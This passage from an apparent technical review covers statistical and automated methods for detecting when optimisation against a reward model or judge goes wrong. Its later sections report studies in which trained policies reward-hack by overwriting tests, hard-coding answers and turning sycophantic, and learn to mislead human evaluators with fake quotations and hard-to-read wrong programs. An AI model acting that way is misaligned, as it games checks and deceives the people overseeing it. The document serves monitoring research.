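### How many outputs the experts must rate

The usual interval for a correlation relies on a transformation that makes the sampling error roughly normal. For Spearman's rho with n outputs:

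$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}$$

With a rho of 0.6 from 50 outputs, Fisher's z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.150. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.76, so the score could be anywhere from rather weak to good.

Detecting a change is harder, because both measurements have sampling error. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from ρ₁ to ρ₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

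$$n = 3 + \frac{2 \times 1.06 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(z_1 - z_2)^2}$$

| Fall in rho | Outputs needed per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.5 | about 810 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | about 230 |
| 0.6 to 0.2 | about 70 |
| 0.6 to 0.0 | about 40 |

With only 50 outputs per checkpoint, the chance of detecting a fall in rank correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 is about 24%, so finding no significant change is only weak evidence that the correlation has held.

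Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 40%. Cutting the rate to 0.5% per check keeps that chance just under 5%, but detecting a fall in rank correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 then takes about 390 outputs instead of about 230.

A fall in the mean rating usually takes fewer outputs to detect. In the invented example, the mean drops from 5.9 to 5.5 between checkpoints 3 and 4. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 100 outputs per checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes some of the variation in difficulty. If the two ratings for each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, about 50 prompts are enough.

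A change in a small correlation is hard to detect without many documents. *CHASE*, a simulation of documents rewritten for search ranking, used a language model to judge quality and measured Spearman's rho between closeness to the ranking target and judged quality every five rounds. Between the first and last rounds, rho fell in all six subject areas, from an average of 0.14 to 0.07. Detecting a fall of that size in one area would take about 3,500 documents per measurement, but each area had at most 200.

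The consistent fall in rho across six areas and five repeats is more convincing than any single fall. A control experiment in three of the areas adds support, since rewriting towards random targets changed rho by 0.001, 0.014 and −0.036, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 for rewriting towards the ranking target.

Low correlations are common with real ratings too. Ryan and colleagues combined existing metrics with new language-model judges and fitted the combination to human feedback on five tasks. With the better of two judge models, Kendall's tau on new data ranged from 0.15 to 0.38. About 80 ratings were enough to fit a metric, but a developer would need far more to detect a moderate fall in its correlation later.

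A metric of this kind can still be a useful target. Ryan and colleagues built one for an airline-booking agent and used it to optimise the agent's prompt. Success on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they optimised for the verified result. The test is too small to show which target was better, and optimising the prompt put much less pressure on the metric than a long reinforcement-learning run would.

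### Outputs that have become more alike

Optimisation often makes outputs more similar, and this alone can lower a correlation. Suppose expert ratings rise in a straight line with the score, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction u of its old value, a Pearson correlation of r becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

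If the correlation between scores and ratings is 0.7, the score accounts for 49% of the variance in ratings and scatter accounts for the other 51%. Halving the spread of the scores cuts the score's contribution to a quarter, or 12.25 on the same scale, while the scatter stays at 51. The score then accounts for 12.25/63.25, or 19%, of the variance, and the correlation falls to 0.44. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it lowers Spearman's rho in much the same way.

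The score is no less accurate in this example. An output that scores 10 points higher still gets the same extra rating on average. A developer should therefore record the slope of the line and the scatter around it, as well as the correlation. If only the spread of scores has changed, the slope and scatter stay the same. A flatter slope or wider scatter suggests that the score has become less accurate.

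Inverting the formula gives an estimate of what the correlation would have been with the original spread. But the estimate is valid only if the slope and scatter haven't changed, so it can't be used to show that the score is still sound.

The choice of sample also affects the correlation, which will be higher if experts rate only the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs than if they rate a random sample. Either design can be useful, but switching designs between checks would look like a change in the score.

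### Raters who disagree

Random disagreement among experts also lowers the correlation. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the standard correction from essay scoring. Let M be the automated score, H₁ and H₂ two experts' ratings, and T the average rating that an output would get from endlessly many such experts. Then

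$$\text{Cor}(M, T) = \frac{\text{Cor}(M, H)}{\sqrt{\text{Cor}(H_1, H_2)}}$$

The correlation between two experts' ratings measures the reliability of a single rating. If it is 0.5, even an automated score that measured quality perfectly could reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with one expert's ratings. Essay-scoring programmes commonly require a correlation of at least 0.70 between human and automated scores, so such a score would barely pass.

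Averaging ratings from several experts raises the limit. If a single rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). The limit is the square root of this reliability, so with R = 0.5 it is 0.82 for two experts and 0.89 for four.

In a simulation at ETS, the American testing organisation, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020, *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*) invented true scores for 10,000 essays and added random errors to simulate human raters and automated scorers. One automated scorer's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true scores. The same scores' correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 when the raters agreed poorly (0.40 with each other) and 0.86 when they agreed well (0.80). The two formulas above predict both results.

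A fall in correlation between checkpoints can come from less reliable expert ratings. This is quite likely under optimisation, because outputs can become more similar and so harder for experts to rank. Suppose true quality accounts for 80% of the variance in single ratings. If the standard deviation of true quality halves and the experts' random errors stay the same, reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A new group of experts could also lower reliability, so it needs measuring at every check.

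ETS researchers also use a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares the score with T instead of with the noisy ratings:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(M - T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Loukina and colleagues found that, for one automated scorer, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 whichever raters they used, while the usual version, R², ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. R² treats the human ratings as the truth.

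A change in the mean score also affects PRMSE, but not a correlation. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.9 with T, the best scale for predicting T, and the same mean as T. Its PRMSE is 0.81. If optimisation raises the mean score until it is one standard deviation of T too high, PRMSE drops to 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, even if the correlation is still 0.9. Because a reward model's scale is arbitrary, a developer who wanted to use PRMSE would have to convert rewards into predicted ratings before training and keep that conversion fixed.

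The main drawback is the amount of data required. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 outputs with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. These outputs must be a random sample. Casabianca and colleagues add that PRMSE has no widely accepted passing mark. All these corrections deal only with random disagreement, so an error that the experts share would remain.

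### Ties, prompts and systems

Experts who rate on a short scale give many outputs the same rating. For Spearman's rho, the usual solution is to give tied outputs the average of the ranks they occupy. Kendall's tau has several versions that treat ties differently. With C pairs in the same order, D in opposite orders, X tied only on the score and Y tied only on the rating, the common version tau-b is

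$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + X)(C + D + Y)}}$$

Suppose five outputs have scores of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Eight pairs have the same order and two are tied on the rating. Tau-b is 8/√(8 × 10), or 0.89. Dividing 8 by all ten pairs gives 0.8, and leaving out the tied pairs gives 1. A developer who switched between checkpoints to software that handles ties differently could mistake the resulting change for drift.

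Optimisation can also create ties. As a policy learns to satisfy a rubric, more of its answers get full marks, and the score can no longer rank them. If all the answers get full marks, the correlation is undefined. The share of answers with full marks is therefore worth recording too.

The correlation can also be positive across prompts when the score ranks the answers to each prompt in the wrong order. Suppose two answers to a hard question have scores of 40 and 42 and ratings of 3.2 and 3.0, and two answers to an easy question have scores of 80 and 82 and ratings of 6.2 and 6.0. Over all four answers, rho is 0.6, because the answers to the easy question have both higher scores and higher ratings. But within each question, the worse answer has the higher score. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so they would favor the worse answers. To catch this, experts need to rate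 several outputs per prompt, and the analyst should calculate the correlation separately for each prompt before averaging.

Translation researchers call a correlation over single sentences or passages "segment-level" and one over the averages of whole systems "system-level". System-level correlation is often much higher because averaging cancels out much of the random error. Suppose the quality of a system's outputs has a variance of 1, the systems' true averages have a variance of 0.09, and the score adds random error with a variance of 10. The correlation is then 0.31 over single outputs and about 0.95 over averages of 1,000 outputs per system.

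A correlation across checkpoints is a system-level correlation, since each checkpoint counts as one system. Averaging over a checkpoint's outputs doesn't cancel the errors that matter most under optimisation, because training makes the same feature, one the score overrates, common to many outputs. A high system-level correlation among ordinary systems therefore gives little assurance about checkpoints from a single training run.

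### Have the raters changed?

Testing organisations have long re-rated old answers to detect rater drift, a change in how strictly people rate. The choice of answers can cause a false alarm, as Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, explain with an extreme example. Suppose ratings are pure noise, so on a second rating half of any group of answers gets a 1 and half gets a 2, whatever they got before. The apparent change then depends entirely on which answers the organisation picks:

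| Answers chosen for re-rating | Old average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rated 1 and 50 rated 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 rated 1 and 90 rated 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 rated 1 and 20 rated 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The same thing happens, more mildly, with real ratings. An answer's high rating is probably due in part to an error in its favor, which usually won't recur when the answer is rated again. A developer who has experts re-rate only the top-rated outputs of earlier checkpoints will tend to see the ratings fall, and may wrongly conclude that the experts have become stricter.

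In simulations, Donoghue and Sgammato found that ordinary paired tests gave far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers from every rating category. The tests worked properly when the sample had the same mix of ratings as the original answers, as a random sample roughly does.

Another solution is to collect two ratings for each answer in the original round. Among answers first rated 4, for example, the analyst compares the second ratings from that round with the new ratings. Repeating this for each first rating and combining the results kept the average false-alarm rate at 1% to 2%. With only 50 answers, even this method often missed moderate shifts, so re-rating a handful of old outputs at each checkpoint can reveal only a large change in how the experts rate.

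### Weekly relabelling at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check that Netflix uses on a language-model judge. The judge reviews short messages that tell viewers why they might like a title. If a message fails any of the required criteria, the system sends it back to the language model that wrote it, with the judge's reason, and allows up to three revisions. This puts some optimisation pressure on the judge, because a revised message can pass without being better.

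Each week during a five-week trial, people relabelled about 300 messages. Every weekly sample had the same proportions of messages that had passed immediately, passed after revision or been dropped by the system. The sample also favoured newer titles, where Kong and colleagues expected problems to appear first. At least three people labelled each message, and the majority label counted as correct.

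Kong and colleagues then compared the judge with the individual raters on three measures: how many bad messages it rejected, how many good ones it passed, and how often it rejected a bad message for the right reason. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the raters' average on any measure. Because the threshold depends on the raters' scores, a week of difficult messages doesn't automatically set off an alert.

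However, disagreement among raters can make the threshold very low. If three raters catch 90%, 85% and 80% of the bad messages, the judge has to catch at least 75%. If they catch 95%, 90% and 70%, the average is the same, but the judge has to catch only 59%. A standard deviation estimated from three raters is also very imprecise.

The judge never triggered an alert during the trial, even on new titles, which is evidence against a large decline in pass-or-fail agreement over five weeks. The check doesn't use a rank correlation or graded ratings, so it doesn't show whether the quality of passing messages changed. Reviewers noticed some messages that met every requirement but were confusing or oddly framed. Kong and colleagues use such recurring patterns to revise the guidelines. A developer who looked only at the agreement figures could not do this.

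### After an alarm

Jarmak lists several possible causes of a weaker correlation: the system may have found a loophole, the experts' standards may have shifted, the software may have lost some results, or the real workload may have moved away from the test sample. To tell these apart, a developer needs to keep each output linked to its score, its ratings, its prompt and the versions of the model and judge.

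If expert ratings suggest that the score no longer ranks outputs properly, the safer course is to stop using it to accept outputs or publish results until new ratings show that it does. Jarmak advises against demanding a higher score instead, because this puts more pressure on a measure that may already be failing and can select more extreme errors. If the workload has changed, the developer should close the old series and start a new baseline.

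Little evidence exists yet on how well such alarms work in live use. Jarmak built one that compares an evaluator's scores with whether code changes survive for 30 days after merging, but has run it only on replayed data. Netflix has tested its response to an alert only offline.

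## Warning signs that need no new human ratings

Experts may have to rate hundreds of outputs per checkpoint to detect a moderate fall in the score's correlation with their ratings, so developers can't run that check every few steps. Other signals require only the models, their outputs and the training log. Developers could use these to decide when to collect new ratings, if the signals change when quality does.

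### Distance from the starting model

KL divergence takes almost no extra computation to track, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already computes the necessary probabilities. A developer who found the divergence at which quality peaked in one run could stop the next run at the same value.

That value doesn't carry over to another method of optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports both methods on the same task. Choosing the best of 12,500 answers gave a KL divergence of only 8.4, while some reinforcement-learning runs passed 150. Part of the difference is real, since reinforcement learning usually moves a model further for the same gain. The rest may come from the measurement. For best-of-n, the researchers used the standard formula. For reinforcement learning, they averaged half the square of the log ratio:

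$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^2\right]$$

They preferred this formula to the plain average of the log ratio, which is noisy and can be negative in a sample. The two agree closely for small changes but not for large ones. If every output the trained policy writes has become e^17.3 times as probable as before, the KL divergence is 17.3, but the formula applied to whole outputs gives 17.3²/2, or about 150.

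KL divergence also doesn't show whether the model has improved or got worse. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 whether the score is perfect or random. And a KL divergence that is safe for one score may be wrong for another. In the same experiments, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent drift, which reduced quality considerably, while the more conservative ways of combining several reward models needed only 0.01.

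### Disagreement within an ensemble

If the reward models in an ensemble make independent errors, an output that exploits one model's error gets a high score only from that model, so the models' scores for that output spread out.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with five small reward models trained on the same labels, differing only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. The labels came from a 7B gold model, which compared pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version, 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among people. A 1.4B policy was then optimised against three combinations of the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

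Here are two answers with invented scores:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The mean favours B, which one reward model overrates. The other two combinations favour A.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the policy on the five models' mean score, the variance among the models nearly tripled. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and rose about 2.5-fold. Noisy labels raise the variance before the policy is trained, so a fixed alarm level would be a poor choice. The change from the run's starting value is more useful, though the researchers did not test an alarm based on it.

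With the variance penalty and flipped labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. The policy had apparently stopped exploiting individual reward models, and its better gold scores support this. But a signal that is part of the training objective is no longer an independent warning sign. Penalising variance pushes the policy towards outputs on which the reward models agree, whether or not they are right.

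With the ensembles, best-of-n ended with a gold score about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or about 75% higher when labels were flipped. The gold score did not decline up to n = 12,500 with either of the two cautious combinations, but it did decline with the mean when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced drift but prevented it only when used with the small KL penalty. Going from four reward models to five usually made little difference.

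### Errors that the ensemble shares

A short calculation shows what disagreement can't detect. Let each reward model's score be the quality q, plus a bias b that all the models share, plus an error e_i of its own. Subtracting the ensemble's mean score gives

$$r_i - \bar{r} = (q + b + e_i) - (q + b + \bar{e}) = e_i - \bar{e}$$

When all the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, it cancels out of the variance between their scores, so a policy can exploit the bias without raising that variance. Adding more models with the same bias doesn't help. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), optimising against such an ensemble leads towards the policy that is optimal for its biased average score.

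Real reward models do share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the five-model experiment. Separate pretraining worked better, and both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model. But some kinds of reward hacking survived even with separate pretraining, because all the reward models made similar mistakes.

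Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give an idea of how much reward hacking can remain when the scores of several reward models are averaged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preference data and measured sycophancy, defined as how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training on one reward model and 49.8% after training on an averaged ensemble. The rates of cheating on programming tests were 3.8%, 56.9% and 40.6%. Averaging therefore prevented about half of the rise in sycophancy and less than a third of the rise in cheating.

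Their alternative is a classifier called the Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer's reward reflects its quality or a flaw in the reward model. A second policy, the Hacker, is trained to get high rewards without being flagged by the Auditor, and its most suspicious answers become training examples. Multiplying each reward by the Auditor's confidence that it reflects quality cut sycophancy to 36.4% and cheating to 18.4%.

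These results come from using the Auditor to filter rewards, so they don't establish how early it could warn a developer. A developer would also have to shift the rewards to be positive before filtering, because multiplying a suspicious answer's reward of −3 by a confidence near zero would raise it to about 0.

### The self-internalisation gap

The next signal needs neither a second reward model nor a judge. In their runs with weak and strong judges, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and drew 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then computed the probability of each answer with and without the rubric. With ℓ for the average log-probability per token, the gap is

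$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right]$$

If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2, so a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with the rubric in view. Apart from its sign and the averaging over tokens, the gap estimates a KL divergence between the same checkpoint with and without the rubric, not between the current model and the starting one.

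In each of the four main runs, the gap had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of three stronger models. This correlation is weaker evidence than the timing of the peaks, because any two curves that rise early and then level off will be highly correlated. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, while the training judge's reward peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, even in the weak-judge runs where the panel's reward had already started to fall.

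An error of 100 steps in a run of about 450 probably does little harm. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward fell by only 0.02 in the 200 steps after its peak. But the signal arrives late, because a developer can recognise a peak only after the gap has started to widen again.

The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge runs, it kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The gap also depends on the policy being able to use the rubric well enough to write differently when it is given the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with 14B and 32B policies and ruled out longer answers as the explanation, but they trained only once in each setting.

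### An agent that reads training logs

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, so they knew which feature to count to find when exploitation began. They also built an agent to find that point without being told the feature. The agent gets the prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores from every step, but not the clean score or the planted bonus.

The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a trick that the policy may have learned, and writes code to count it. It then narrows down the training step at which the trick spread and checks some high-scoring outputs. If the evidence supports none of its suspicions, it should finish without an alert.

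The table compares the steps it chose with those chosen by two simpler methods, a coding agent and a fixed monitor. All three used the language model Qwen3.5-plus. The coding agent could also read the log and write code, but had no special procedure. The fixed monitor read three outputs, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

| Planted bias | Reference onset and range | Log-reading agent | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
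|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| Particular words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Three-part layout, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

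The log-reading agent's dates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the three-part layout, which spread so gradually that it had no clear start. Four of the agent's six dates fell within the reference range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. The fixed monitor did no better when it was also given the scores. A coding agent based on Claude Opus dated the three-part layout to step 121, 180 steps too early.

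These figures probably overstate how well the agent would do in real use. Each run had one planted bias with a large bonus, whereas a real judge has many smaller biases mixed together. Where the researchers repeated an attempt, they averaged the dates and left out attempts that raised no alert, so a single attempt could do worse. The agent also had the complete log, including late outputs in which the trick was obvious. The test shows that the agent can date drift afterwards, which helps in choosing an earlier checkpoint to return to, but not that it would have warned anyone in time.

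### Stress tests of the score

A stress test changes an output in a known way and checks whether the score responds as it should. Rewriting an answer in plainer form without changing its content should leave the score about the same. Replacing a correct drug dose with a dangerous one should lower the score a lot.

Stiennon and colleagues ran such a test by adding a question to summaries, and Amrhein and Sennrich ran one by altering numbers in translations. Wang and colleagues mention a more general method from Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), *Detecting proxy gaming in RL and LLM alignment via evaluator stress tests*. They describe its setting as DPO and systems other than language models.

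Developers can watch for drift by having a language model rewrite the outputs from each checkpoint in the same plain style, then scoring the rewritten versions. Suppose the average score rises from 60 to 86 during training, but the rewritten versions score 58 and 71. The gain shrinks from 26 points to 13, so half of it came from presentation. This works only if the rewriting preserves the content, which someone has to check on a sample.

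Stress tests can find a flaw before training starts, but only if the tester thinks of the right change. A tester who found PESQ's weakness to a click could still have missed its other loopholes. A stress test could also have raised a false alarm about drift in Wang and colleagues' runs by finding the two planted biases that never spread.

### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast when a policy will start cheating under a planned training recipe (the starting model, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate). They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs cheat.

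Their data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, with 33 recipes, over 19 million outputs and about 9,000 GPU hours. In some runs, the Qwen3 policies, with 0.6B or 4B parameters, could cheat by overwriting the tests, and in others by hard-coding answers to the test examples shown in the prompt.

Cheating more often before training did not always mean an earlier onset, so the starting rate is not enough for a forecast. SimHack instead simulates the training. For each prompt, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes (a correct answer, cheating, or anything else) and repeats two steps. It draws a batch of outcomes B from the current probabilities S, and then updates those probabilities roughly as follows:

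$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor α strengthens or weakens what the policy already tends to do on each prompt. The term β adds new tendencies, including cheating that spreads from one prompt to others. Deng and colleagues fit α and β to real runs, then simulate each new recipe 100 times to get a range of onset dates.

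In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model and forecast the onset for eight unseen recipes on the 4B model. They had trained the 4B model ten times on each recipe. They compared each forecast with the median onset in five of that recipe's runs, and used the median of the other five as an alternative forecast.

| Forecast | Error in median onset | Spearman's rho across recipes |
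|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

A simulator can beat real runs here because onset varies widely between runs of the same recipe, so a median of five runs is imprecise. This variation also means that any fixed forecast would miss by roughly 12% or more, about half the difference between the two sets of real runs. SimHack was therefore about as accurate as this test could show. The ranking is less certain because, with eight recipes, the usual 95% interval for a rho of 0.85 runs from about 0.35 to 0.97.

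Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four prompt orderings designed to delay cheating. In real training, cheating began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. Correct answers without cheating, measured before cheating began, rose by a relative 4.7%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one of the ordinary orderings put easy problems first, which led to early cheating. Drawing more outputs per prompt also tended to make cheating start earlier, presumably because the policy was more likely to find the trick by chance.

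The forecast needs earlier runs on the same pool of prompts and a detector that can already recognise the cheating. It can't predict a trick nobody has labelled or a gradual decline in writing quality. A developer would also probably want to stop well before reaching the threshold of half of all outputs.

### Cost, lead time and false alarms

| Signal | Extra work | Earliest warning | Evidence on false alarms |
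|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Almost none in reinforcement learning | When the policy passes a chosen distance | Goes off in any healthy run that moves far enough |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models score every output | During training, as the variance rises | No tested threshold |
| Self-internalisation gap | 3,000 new answers per check | Shortly after the peak | None in two strong-judge runs, by the panel's standard |
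| Log-reading agent | A language model studies the log | After the trick has spread | All six test runs had drifted |
| Stress test | Rewriting and rescoring outputs | Before training | May find flaws that the policy never exploits |
| SimHack | About ten small training runs | Before training | Forecasts a date, not whether drift will occur |

The gap appears to take much less compute than the panel it replaces. Medical rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, so grading 300 answers with three models takes over 23,000 verdicts per checkpoint. SimHack's compute requirements are harder to judge. The average run in its dataset took about 28 GPU hours, which is small compared with a large training run but more than most developers would use for a single small one.

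There is little evidence on how often these signals give false alarms. A detector that raises no alarm in two healthy runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, because at that rate it would raise no alarm in either run 5% of the time. Ten healthy runs without an alarm would lower that limit to 26%. Until someone runs such tests, an alarm from any of these signals is a better reason to collect human ratings than to abandon a run.

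### Tests against human ratings

KL divergence is the warning sign with the most direct human evidence, which comes from the series of summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues had labellers judge. Those results cover one reward model and one kind of text, so they support the general pattern but not any particular KL limit.

Most of the evidence for the other signals comes from models rather than human raters. The gold model in the five-member ensemble experiment was trained on human preferences, but no one rated the optimised answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the gap with their panel, but they had checked that panel against experts only on answers from other models. Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which programs counted as cheating, and Deng and colleagues relied on automated detectors.

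Wang and colleagues used human labels to check their reference dates. Five of the authors labelled 120 outputs from before, around and after the onset in four runs, without knowing which was which. They marked the planted trick as absent, emerging or dominant, and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90). This suggests that people can see the trick spreading, but the labels don't measure whether the answers got worse.

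A proper test of these warning signs would need human ratings from before and after each alarm, in runs that drifted and in runs that did not. Developers who already have experts rate outputs at intervals could do this with little extra work by logging the automated signals at the same checkpoints and comparing them with the ratings after the run.

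## When human ratings are themselves misled

The checks described so far mostly treat careful human ratings as accurate, or nearly so. But reward models learn from human judgements, including people's consistent mistakes. If people tend to believe confident answers, training against such a model can make answers more confident but no more accurate, and people will then rate them higher.

Suppose a rating equals an output's quality plus a bonus for how convincing it sounds, and the score predicts the rating with some random error. Training raises this bonus by 2 points for every output and leaves quality unchanged. The mean score and the mean rating both rise by 2 points, and the rank correlation between them stays the same. A developer who compared scores with expert ratings at every checkpoint would wrongly conclude that quality had improved.

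Adding more raters or using a simulated judge would not expose an error that people share. Raters' inconsistency isn't always random, either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it was systematically biased in two sets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The most direct test for shared errors is a task whose right answer is known without relying on the raters.

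### Wrong answers that people accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to judge the model's answer.

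In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output.

The researchers used three rewards for reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on human verdicts on the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had usually written only a few simple tests.

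| Task and reward | Approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The table is enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Let A be the share of outputs that evaluators approved, E the share they judged wrongly, and c the share that were correct. Adding A and E counts every correct output once, because evaluators either approved it or wrongly rejected it, and counts every approved wrong output twice. So

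$$\text{share of outputs both wrong and approved} = \frac{A + E - c}{2}$$

If c stayed constant, this share rose by 8.4 points with the general reward model and by about 14 points in programming, which accounts for nearly all the extra approval. With the task-specific reward model, the share rose by 10.8 points, more than approval did, so evaluators must have approved fewer correct answers.

The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model was better at inventing evidence, such as fake quotations containing statistics. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but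 only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

In programming, a developer who chose the reward that best matched human verdicts would have chosen the two-test reward, which taught the model to mislead evaluators. Its Pearson correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

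As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than in the main runs. Approval was therefore a poor guide to which training had worked.

### A dispute about the training setup

The most serious objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to argue instead. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original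 training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the run with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reversed only the passage change, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from providing the full passage, though the newer model or the added reasoning also affected the result.

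According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the limited information as part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long source. This is a fair defence of a reward model that can't verify facts, but a weaker one of hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, since no sensible developer would do that on purpose.

The objection doesn't refute the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation with people, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers would have been. They also did not retrain the other two models. For the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The original study is good evidence that people can accept more of a model's wrong outputs after it is trained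 on a reward that can't check the facts, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in well-run training.

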